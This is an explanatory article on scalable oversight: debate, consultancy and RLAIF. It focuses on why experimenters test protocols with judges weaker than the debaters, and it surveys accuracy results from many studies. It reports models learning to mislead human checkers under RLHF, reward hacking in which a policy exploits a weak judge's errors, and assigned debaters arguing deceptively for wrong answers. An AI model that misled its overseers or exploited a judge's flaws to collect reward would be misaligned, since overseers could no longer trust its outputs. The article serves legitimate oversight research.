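# Weak-judge accuracy as a measure of scalable oversight protocols

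## What is an oversight protocol, and what does judge accuracy measure?

A scalable oversight protocol is a procedure by which a less capable supervisor, with help from AI, judges the output of a more capable AI model. The supervisor may be a person or another model. Such procedures matter because developers train AI models largely on feedback. A model produces an answer, a rater scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the goal as supervision that stays reliable after models reach and pass human level. Researchers usually score a protocol by judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the supervisor reaches the right answer.

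Feedback is only as good as the rater's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters score or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is then trained to raise its predicted score. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true from false, this trains models merely to sound truthful.

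Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give direct evidence that this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then paid people to check the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After RLHF, the checkers approved more outputs (6 to 9 percentage points more on the stories, depending on the reward used, and 14 more on the programs), but the share of correct outputs barely changed. On the stories, under one of the two rewards, the rate at which checkers accepted wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The time limit surely explains part of this, but the concern here is with supervisors who can't check everything.

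### One question through each protocol

Every protocol has a judge, the person or model that reads the material and gives the verdict. A debater is a model that argues for an answer against an opponent, and a consultant is a model that argues for an answer without an opponent. For example, the question might be "Is 8,051 a prime number?" The right answer is no, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Those factors are tedious to find by hand but easy to check once somebody names them.

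In direct question answering, the judge sees only the question and the two options. It tries some small divisors, finds that none divides the number, and may well answer yes. No stronger model takes part, so this is a baseline and not an oversight protocol.

Consultancy gives the judge one stronger model as an adviser. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the adviser is dishonest half the time. The experimenter assigns the consultant one of two answers at random, right or wrong, and the consultant argues for it. The judge questions the consultant over several rounds and then picks an answer. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime. A consultant assigned "no" will name the factors 83 and 97, which the judge can check with one multiplication. A consultant assigned "yes" can truthfully report that no prime up to 79 divides 8,051, which may mislead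 a judge who doesn't ask about 83. If the judge does ask, the consultant can lie, and the judge has to do the division to check.

Debate adds an opposing model. In the version that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the experimenter assigns two models opposite answers and has them argue for three rounds. In each round they write either simultaneously, seeing only the earlier rounds, or in turn. Each can reason in private first, and the judge reads only the arguments. The judge then sees the impressive list of failed divisors next to the claim that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and can check that claim by multiplying.

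These are assigned roles, meaning that the experimenter decides who defends which answer. With open roles, a model chooses. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant pick its side and then training it to be as convincing as possible. He reasoned that if the best case for the true answer convinces the judge more than the best case for the false one, a reward-seeking consultant does best by choosing the true answer, whatever its other motives. If the false case is more convincing, the same incentive favors the false answer. A consultant that mistakes 8,051 for a prime will also argue for yes, and there is no opponent to object.

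Kenton and colleagues (2024) added open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model would give if asked directly, and its opponent defends the other answer. For the open versions of debate and consultancy, they reused the assigned-role transcripts instead of generating new arguments. They kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice, and in each debate they treated the debater with that answer as the protagonist.

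### Computing judge accuracy

Suppose there are N questions with known correct answers. Judge accuracy is the number of verdicts that match the known answer, divided by N. For debate, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compute it over debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side has the abler advocate. For consultancy they run every question twice and take the mean:

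accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant defends the correct answer + accuracy when it defends the incorrect one)

A judge who always sides with the consultant scores 100% on the half of questions where the consultant argues for the correct answer and 0% on the half where it argues for the wrong one. The average is 50%, the same as a coin flip. An average above 50% therefore reflects some ability to tell a sound argument from an unsound one, or some prior knowledge of the answer.

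With open roles, that floor no longer applies, and the same credulous judge scores whatever the consultant would have scored alone. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues (2024), the stronger model's own choice was correct on 88% of questions with a source text, 84% of text-only questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. A judge could therefore score 84% on the text-only questions without a source by always agreeing with the consultant, which involves no supervision. In a comment on Roger's post, one of the researchers behind the earlier consultancy experiments explained that the even split starts every protocol from 50/50 so that the information the judge gains is visible and comparable. The split was never a proposal for how to use consultancy in practice.

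The best-known figures come from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on long passages. Khan and colleagues used hard questions about science-fiction stories and showed the story to the debaters but not to the judge. Language-model judges answered 48% correctly on their own, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88% in the same three conditions. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Michael and colleagues, who used people as debaters and consultants as well as judges, found 84% accuracy for debate and 74% for consultancy. Judge accuracy therefore depends on the combination of judge, debaters, protocol and question set, and a figure such as 76% is hard to interpret without knowing all of them.

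To score a judge's verdicts, the experimenter must already know the correct answers. QuALITY's answers come from annotators who read the passage with no time limit. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all of those annotators answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. Kenton and colleagues (2024) turned existing multiple-choice tests into two-choice questions by pairing the correct option with a random wrong one.

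Oversight protocols are meant for questions whose answers can't be checked. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, mention summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and subjective value judgments. They observe that where correct answers exist, a developer would train on them directly and not need a judge. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers, but hide the answers from everyone in the exchange and use them only for grading. This assumes that a protocol that works on checkable questions also works on uncheckable ones, which no accuracy figure can test. It's probably the best anyone can do, but false arguments may well be easiest to expose on questions with one agreed answer.

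### Verdicts as reward and verdicts as advice

A developer can run an oversight protocol during training and turn the verdicts into reward, or a person can run it when facing a real decision and act on the outcome. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study the second use in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where someone must decide whether to accept an answer that a fixed model has already given. They liken this situation to consultancy.

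The procedures differ as well as the purposes. In Roger's scheme, the judge scores the consultant's case throughout training, but after training the user takes the side the consultant picks, without a judge. A wrong verdict on a live decision spoils that decision, but in training it rewards whatever argument misled the judge, and the model will face the same judge again.

When the judge is itself a model, training on its verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLAIF replaces the probability that a human prefers one output to another with the probability that an AI does, and the open issue is how the AI's bias affects what the trained model learns. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) describes two ways to turn feedback into reward. In the older one, a model compares pairs of outputs, and a reward model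 learns from those comparisons and scores outputs during training. In the direct one, the judging model rates each output from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

Kenton and colleagues (2026) use a simpler conversion for debate. One copy of the model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, another writes a critique, and the judge votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is correct. If six votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. If the problem is whether 8,051 is prime, a solver that wrongly answers "prime", supports it with a table of failed divisors and wins six votes still gets 0.75, and training makes such answers more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to collect reward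 through errors like this instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids this particular error because an automatic check compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives "prime" no reward, but it works only when a reference answer is available.

### The 2018 debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a way of training AI. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. The agents choose their own answers, which may be the same, and neither has to lie. Later experimenters added the requirement that one agent lie. After training, a user can use the stated answer without reading the debate.

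The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration, but can rule on the last point. A strong opponent would have raised any worse flaw instead.

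They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a single agent may give H an argument x to check, H can answer the questions in NP, for which "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts" gives the right answer; the factors 83 and 97 are such an x. If an opponent may then reply with any y, the condition becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", which defines the next level above NP. With a number of alternating turns that grows polynomially with the question's length, debate covers PSPACE, the questions a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory. The result assumes that both sides play perfectly, which is a lot to expect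 of trained models.

Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels and then left unchanged. It got 59.4% right from six such pixels and 48.2% from four. Two players, one assigned to be honest and the other to lie, saw the whole image. Each declared a digit, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. A search program, rather than trained models, picked the players' moves, simulating 10,000 continuations each time.

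Accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed. Much of the gain depended on making the liar name its digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to commit and could win on any wrong guess, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The judge was limited by what it could see. Few models outperformed people at interesting tasks in 2018, so the experiment replaced "thinks better" with "knows more", in the proposal's words. The QuALITY debates make the same substitution by hiding the story from the judge.

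### Sandwiching, and the choice of judge

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested a way to study supervisors who really know less than the model. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, so that its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. They then look for a method that lets the less able group reproduce the judgments of the more able one. For example, people who can't program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers would, or people who speak only English might supervise a model that translates into French.

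Bowman and colleagues turned this into an experimental design. Non-experts work with the model, without expert help, until they are satisfied with the result. Experts then assess how well they did. For a first trial, they relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The tasks were MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY with five minutes per question.

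| Percentage correct | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model, using only conversation, did better than either did alone but still fell well short of the experts. The trial was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants counted for each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each task because that person, unaided, beat the model (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY). Those two didn't need help with oversight, so their scores would be little evidence of whether the help worked. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors of superhuman systems would not.

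In sandwiching, the supervisor is less capable than the model by design. When the judge is a language model, the experimenter has to choose how capable it should be relative to the debaters. An equally capable judge is the easiest to find, since a copy of the debater will do. Lee and colleagues tried something close to this in ordinary RLAIF. When they trained a model on feedback from a labeller its own size, human evaluators preferred its summaries to those of the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the labeller was much larger. They present the result as a step towards self-improvement, in which a model gets better without a more capable teacher. Kenton and colleagues (2024) likewise consider an equally capable judge relevant to self-improvement, and a weaker judge relevant to scalable oversight.

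In the 8,051 example, if a judge as capable as the debaters answers correctly after a debate, it might have found the factor 83 without the debate. A weaker judge probably couldn't have found it alone, but it might also fail to follow the argument or get the multiplication wrong.

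## Why test with a judge weaker than the debaters?

Kenton and colleagues (2024) chose weaker judges because they were studying oversight, not self-improvement. In their inference-only experiment, they prompted existing models to play each role and did not train the debaters on the verdicts. They describe judge accuracy in that setting as a "proxy" for how useful a protocol would be as a training signal, meaning the reward used to update the stronger model. They needed a proxy because the theory of debate guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have trained against the weak judge and their play has converged.

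The argument for a weaker judge has four premises:

1. In the situation that oversight protocols exist for, the supervisor is less capable than the model.
2. The model's reward comes from the supervisor's verdicts.
3. Training therefore teaches the model the supervisor's errors along with its correct judgments.
4. A judge as capable as the debaters reaches most of its correct verdicts with knowledge it had before the debate.

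If these premises hold, a useful test starts with a judge that answers many questions incorrectly on its own and measures how many of those answers the protocol corrects. The last two premises need some qualification.

### The weaker supervisor and its verdicts

Researchers test with a weaker judge partly because they expect supervisors to be weaker than the models they train. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run, but under current methods they would still have to rate it.

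In RLAIF, the reward comes from the judge's verdicts. Most debate experiments, however, ask the judge to choose between two given answers, which is not quite the task needed to produce a reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a setup closer to that task. A proposer writes its own solution to a programming or logic problem and argues for it. A critic comments on the solution and may agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge, who sees the same problem, then labels the solution correct or incorrect, and a developer could use that label directly as the reward.

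When a judge's verdicts are used for training, accepting a wrong solution does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it reinforces flawed reasoning rather than just withholding a reward the model deserved. Elasky and colleagues found that debate, where it helped, cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, while the rate of wrongful rejections stayed roughly flat. Judge accuracy would understate this improvement because it weights both errors equally.

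### Does a model learn its supervisor's mistakes?

A model can outperform the supervisor that trained it. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on correct labels to serve as the supervisor, then fine-tuned a much larger model on the small model's labels for new examples, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. On language tasks, with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap in performance between the supervisor and the copy trained on correct labels. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the larger models usually closed only about a tenth of the gap.

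The students picked up some of their supervisors' errors, and often agreed with a supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. On the ChatGPT data, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training examples. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap closed on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

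So the claim that the supervisor's errors become the model's is too strong for training by imitation. It fits reinforcement learning better, a step that Burns and colleagues left out. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers, and training reinforces those that get the most reward. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of answers. Right answers are rewarded 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%, so training still favors right answers. Now suppose the judge's only fault is that it accepts any proof that confidently appeals to a famous theorem. If few proofs do this when training starts, the judge might be 95% accurate at that point. But the model can still get full reward this way without solving the problem, and it will do so more and more often as training continues.

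Kenton and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of reward hacking worst when the judge is weaker than the policy, the model being trained. The number of errors the judge makes probably matters less than whether the policy can find one and exploit it repeatedly. A weak judge is a better test than an equally strong one partly because it is more likely to make such errors.

### What an equal judge already knows

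Suppose the judge is a copy of the debaters, answers 90% of questions correctly by itself and scores 91% after debate. Debate added only one point to its score. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore argues that experimenters must account for what the judge believed beforehand. In one of its comparisons, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge by about five and a half points, from 84.85% to 90.40%. In the same comparison, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although that drop could be chance (p = 0.068).

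Starting accuracy alone doesn't rule out equal judges, since an experimenter could subtract it whatever the judge's strength. The larger problem is that an equal judge's improvement can't come from the debaters' greater knowledge, and oversight needs knowledge to pass from a stronger model into a weaker judge's verdict. When the judge is a copy of the debaters and reads the same material, they know nothing that it doesn't. It may still gain from a second look at the problem or from reading a line of reasoning it hadn't tried, but neither gain shows how a less capable judge would do. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues (2024) remark that Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging its own copies on questions with no hidden text, "doesn't inform much about scalable oversight".

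A copy also tends to share the debaters' blind spots. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models each produced wrong answers, and every model then judged all of those answers in a fresh context without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each mistake was, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were consistently higher when the judge had produced it. An equal judge therefore knows more than a weaker one but may be worse at catching the debaters' particular errors.

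### Performance gap recovered

To compare protocols across judges of different strengths, it helps to relate the judge's gain to the gain that was available. Burns and colleagues introduced performance gap recovered for their trained students, as the fraction of the distance between the weak supervisor and the correctly trained strong model that the student covers. For an inference-only test of debate, the corresponding quantity is

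performance gap recovered = (judge's accuracy with the protocol − judge's accuracy alone) ÷ (debaters' accuracy − judge's accuracy alone)

Suppose a judge scores 60% alone and 76% with debate, and the debaters score 90% when they answer the questions themselves. The gap between the judge and the debaters is 30 points, and debate raises the judge's score by 16, so it recovers about 53% of the gap. If debate had lowered the judge's score to 54%, the share recovered would be −20%. The share can also exceed 100%, because a judge who combines two debaters' arguments might do better than either debater alone.

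If the judge is a copy of the debaters and sees the same material, it scores 90% alone, just as they do, so the denominator is zero and the quantity is undefined. Hiding a text from the judge would restore a gap, but the gap would come from missing information rather than weaker ability.

A judge only slightly weaker than the debaters is nearly as poor a choice, because the gap between their accuracies can be smaller than the sampling error. If the judge scores 88% alone and the debaters score 90%, one extra point counts as 50% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues (2024) sampled 128 questions per task, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 points for an accuracy near 90%. Chance alone could therefore move the measured share of the gap recovered below zero or above 100%.

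The ratio also depends on which accuracies are used to compute it. Kenton and colleagues (2026) report that debate recovered 45% of a gap, but they computed this from the accuracy of trained models, with ordinary RLAIF as the baseline and RLVR as the ceiling. That figure isn't comparable with one computed from judges' verdicts.

The formula defines "weaker" as "worse at answering the questions", which may be the wrong kind of weakness. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models in which the debater solved more problems than the judge. They scored verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting every solution.

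| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

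Debate did not improve the verdicts with Qwen3.5-35B, which outscored its judge by 13 points at solving problems. It helped considerably with Qwen3.5-122B, which outscored its judge by only 8.5 points, though debate's gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Of the correct verdicts reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% after a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, an experimenter choosing a weak judge should probably measure both how well it solves problems and how well it checks answers.

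### Generating answers and checking them

A judge as strong as the debaters makes sense if a model can recognize a right answer more reliably than it can produce one. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Factoring 8,051 is an extreme case. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, debaters that solved 60% to 74% of problems judged solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time. A judge that accepted every solution would be right about as often as the solver, so the higher accuracy reflects some ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

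In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much such checking helps across 37 models and nine sets of problems. Their "verifier gain" is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's own accuracy. It estimates the improvement from generating answers until the verifier accepts one. If a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 54 right and 12 wrong. About 82% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. If the verifier accepts 70% of wrong answers instead, the gain falls to about 6 points.

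Models gained most when a model from another family checked their answers and least when they checked their own. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers that came from themselves or their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves less for a separate check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This difference is large enough to take seriously, even though counting phrases is a crude way to detect checking.

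The gap also varies with the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one earlier study that found no gap on a set of factual questions and another that found models were better at generating than at verifying. In its own experiments, models learned invented facts, and a gap appeared only within a certain range of exposure to those facts. An equal judge's accuracy therefore shows how well one model checks its own kind of answer on one kind of task. This is useful for studying self-improvement, where a model has to learn from its own checking.

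### Debate among equals

"Multi-agent debate" usually refers to a different procedure from debate before a judge. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. There is no judge or winner, and the copies usually converge on one answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, a single copy scored 77%, a majority vote among copies 81% and debate 85%. Sometimes the copies reached the right answer even when all of them had started with a wrong one. Du and colleagues suggested using the resulting answers as training data in a self-improvement loop.

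They tested only 100 of these problems, and debate used more computation than the vote did. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the experiment on the full set of 1,319 problems and gave both methods the same number of responses. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% and majority voting 88.2%. A single response scored 76.7%, so debate improved accuracy, but answering independently and voting improved it more. Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to review and revise its own answers, and its score on 200 of the problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. They concluded that the models of the time could not properly judge their own reasoning.

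Later models have not clearly changed this. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of a model generally did better when each revised its own answer alone than when they debated without guidance. With one reasoning model, debate on a set of hard arithmetic problems used 22,346 tokens (units of text) per question, compared with 12,461 for revising alone and 1,811 for a single answer.

In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) ran debates among the judges themselves. Three small models each gave a verdict on whether a student model's solution was correct, then criticized one another's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. No debate beat its strongest member working alone. The best result, 87.04%, came from three copies of Qwen3-4B, but one copy scored 87.81% alone. When the judges were different models, the best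 debate fell 3.29 points short of its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues think a one-word verdict gives the judges little to argue about, so a confident wrong judge can sway one that was right. Voting without debate barely improved on the best single judge, with 89.61% for the top three-judge panel against 89.55%, because the best judges mostly made the same mistakes.

This is only weak evidence about oversight. The judges in *SLMJury* were given the reference answer, so they didn't need a stronger model's help to find it. The experiment also tested only one debate procedure, on yes-or-no verdicts. It does suggest that debate adds little when no participant knows more than the others, but oversight protocols are meant for situations where some participants do know more.

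### What equal judges are good for

Models of the same generation do grade each other in practice. Lee and colleagues, for example, tested a labeller no larger than the model being trained. A developer who plans to train this way should test with a judge as strong as the debaters, because training will use one too.

Testing with an equal judge can also show whether a protocol does harm. When a weak judge does badly after a debate, the arguments may have misled it or it may have failed to follow them. An equal judge can presumably follow arguments that it could have written. If it does worse with the debate than without it, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in Kenton and colleagues' (2024) experiments, the arguments have probably persuaded it to give up correct answers.

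A poor result with a strong judge is a reason for caution about a protocol, but not enough to reject it, because the best protocol for a strong judge may not be the best for a weak one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step and the judge checks their consensus. The weakest judge did better with the collaborative procedure, by 6.3% on average. Stronger judges did better with debate, by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison covers only one pair of advisers, but testing only the stronger judges would have led to the wrong choice of protocol for the weakest.

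### A model judging its successor

Kenton and colleagues (2026) consider it natural for developers to use each generation of models to judge the next during training. On this view, a realistic weak judge is a recent and fairly capable model, somewhat less capable than the one it supervises. Using a model from several generations back would make the test unnecessarily hard, and using an equally capable judge would make it too easy.

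The paper's experiment imitates this arrangement with a larger and a smaller model from the Gemini 2.5 series. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. So a fixed judge that starts out equal to the policy becomes weaker than it as training succeeds, which is another reason to care about weak judges.

Elasky and colleagues tested a real case of a model judging its successor, with Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 solved about twice as many of the logic puzzles as Opus 4.5, but debate still improved Opus 4.5's verdicts more than it improved the judge's verdicts in any other pair. One set of 120 puzzles is thin evidence, and Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the verdicts.

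If each model can judge a slightly stronger one, a chain of small steps might extend supervision to much stronger models. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, passing labels through two models of intermediate size before training the largest. It worked better than one big step, especially for the larger students. In early trials, however, the same method brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on the preference data. A small gap in ability also doesn't prevent the judge and debaters from sharing blind spots. An older model from the same developer probably belongs to the same family as its successor, and Lu and colleagues found that checking within a family helped less than checking across families.

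Kenton and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their judge and policy have similar architectures and training data. A person judging a superhuman model, or a trusted weak model judging a much stronger untrusted one, might fail in quite different ways from their judge. But a developer who trains each model against the previous one would also have a similar judge and policy, and a test with an unrelated weak judge would leave out that similarity.

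## How do results change between weaker and equal judges?

The most direct evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues (2024), who kept the debaters the same and changed only the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro played every debater and consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. On text questions where judge and debaters saw the same material, debate made both the weakest judge and the equal judge less accurate than when they answered alone. It helped the two judges in between slightly or not at all.

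### Four judges on nine tasks

The experiment used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks came with a text that only the debaters could read. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA (very hard science questions) in which the text was an expert's explanation of the right answer.

Five tasks had no hidden text: GPQA in its ordinary form, MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods), PrOntoQA (logic puzzles) and grade-school mathematics problems. In the logic puzzles, the judge chooses between a correct chain of reasoning and a copy with its statements negated. In the mathematics problems, it chooses between two short programs, only one of which computes the right result. On either of these tasks, a judge answering alone already has two worked solutions to compare, which probably leaves less for debaters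 to add. The ninth task, MMMU, consists of college-level questions about images that all participants can see. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge for this task because it was the only one that could read images.

Each debate had three rounds, in which both debaters wrote at the same time, with a limit of 150 words per turn. Debaters wrote four versions of each turn, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. The judge then answered without writing any reasoning.

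To compare two protocols, Kenton and colleagues grouped tasks of the same type and ran a paired permutation test. They randomly swapped the two protocols' results on individual questions, repeated this 10,000 times, and counted how often the difference was at least as large as the real one. They treated the result as significant if this happened in less than 5% of the repeats (p < 0.05).

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, hidden text | Debate compared with answering alone, no hidden text |
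|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (equal judge) | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, debate made no significant difference to the equal judge (p = 0.11). It did gain from debate when the debaters had a text it couldn't see. But all four judges, even the weaker ones, did best when they read the text themselves.

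Better models were better judges overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate and Gemma 7B the least, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro fell between them with about the same accuracy. The equal judge therefore lost accuracy on the questions without hidden text relative to its own high starting point. A developer who looked only at accuracy after debate would have picked Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge and might not have noticed that debate was making it less accurate.

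Kenton and colleagues also tried cutting the debates to one round, letting debaters speak in turn, giving the judge six worked examples and showing each question with the answers in both orders. None of these changes made a consistent difference. Asking the judge to reason in writing before answering, which usually helps models, either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning may disregard better reasoning from the debaters, but this is a guess.

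### Are only the middle judges informative?

For the questions without hidden text, Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B is probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro has no disadvantage for the debaters to make up. They therefore consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the judges most indicative of scalable oversight, and these judges show "either small or no benefit" over answering alone.

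This band was identified after the results were in, and this interpretation means setting aside the two of the four judges that did worse with debate. With so few judges, almost any pattern could be given a similar explanation. If debate had helped only Gemma 7B, for example, someone could have argued that it helps most when the gap is widest.

The objection is weaker for the equal judge. The reason for excluding that judge comes from the purpose of the experiment and would apply equally if debate had helped. Kenton and colleagues also criticize earlier tests by others for using equal judges.

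The case for leaving out Gemma 7B depends more on the results, but other results from the same experiment support it. Gemma 7B was the only judge that gained nothing from debate when the debaters could quote a text the judge had not seen. When Kenton and colleagues added six examples to its prompt, it stopped giving valid answers to debates on three of the tasks, apparently because the prompt had become too long for it. Results from such a judge would be of little use for evaluating any protocol that involves reading a long exchange. Future experiments could set a rule in advance to exclude any judge that gains nothing from debate when the debaters have a text hidden from the judge.

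Whether a judge is too weak also depends on how much it has to read. In the hidden-text debates of Khan and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held steady. So GPT-3.5 did worse in longer debates here, even though it counts as an informative judge in another experiment.

A more serious problem is that the positive result is weak. If debate had no effect on any of the four judges and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The usual correction for running four tests lowers the threshold to 0.0125, and GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037 is above that. The p-values of 0.037 and 0.1 also don't show that debate helped GPT-3.5 more than it helped Gemini 1.0 Pro. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that debate does little harm to moderately weak judges, but only weak evidence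 that it helps them.

Later summaries differ in how they describe these results. In their abstract, Kenton and colleagues call the results without hidden text "mixed". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a broader review of safety methods, describes debate as not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly. That description omits the GPT-3.5 result, but it seems fair given the number of tests.

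### Why did debate hurt the equal judge?

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, gave the wrong verdict. Half were on logic puzzles and half on TruthfulQA questions. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzle debates, the judge made a logical error. The debater arguing for the right answer had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge did not act on it.

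On TruthfulQA the causes were more varied. Six of the 12 questions were ambiguous, and the debater defending the wrong answer won by choosing a convenient interpretation. In two cases the honest debater argued poorly, and in two more the judge overlooked part of the question. The judge made a logical mistake on one question, and another could not be settled without outside information.

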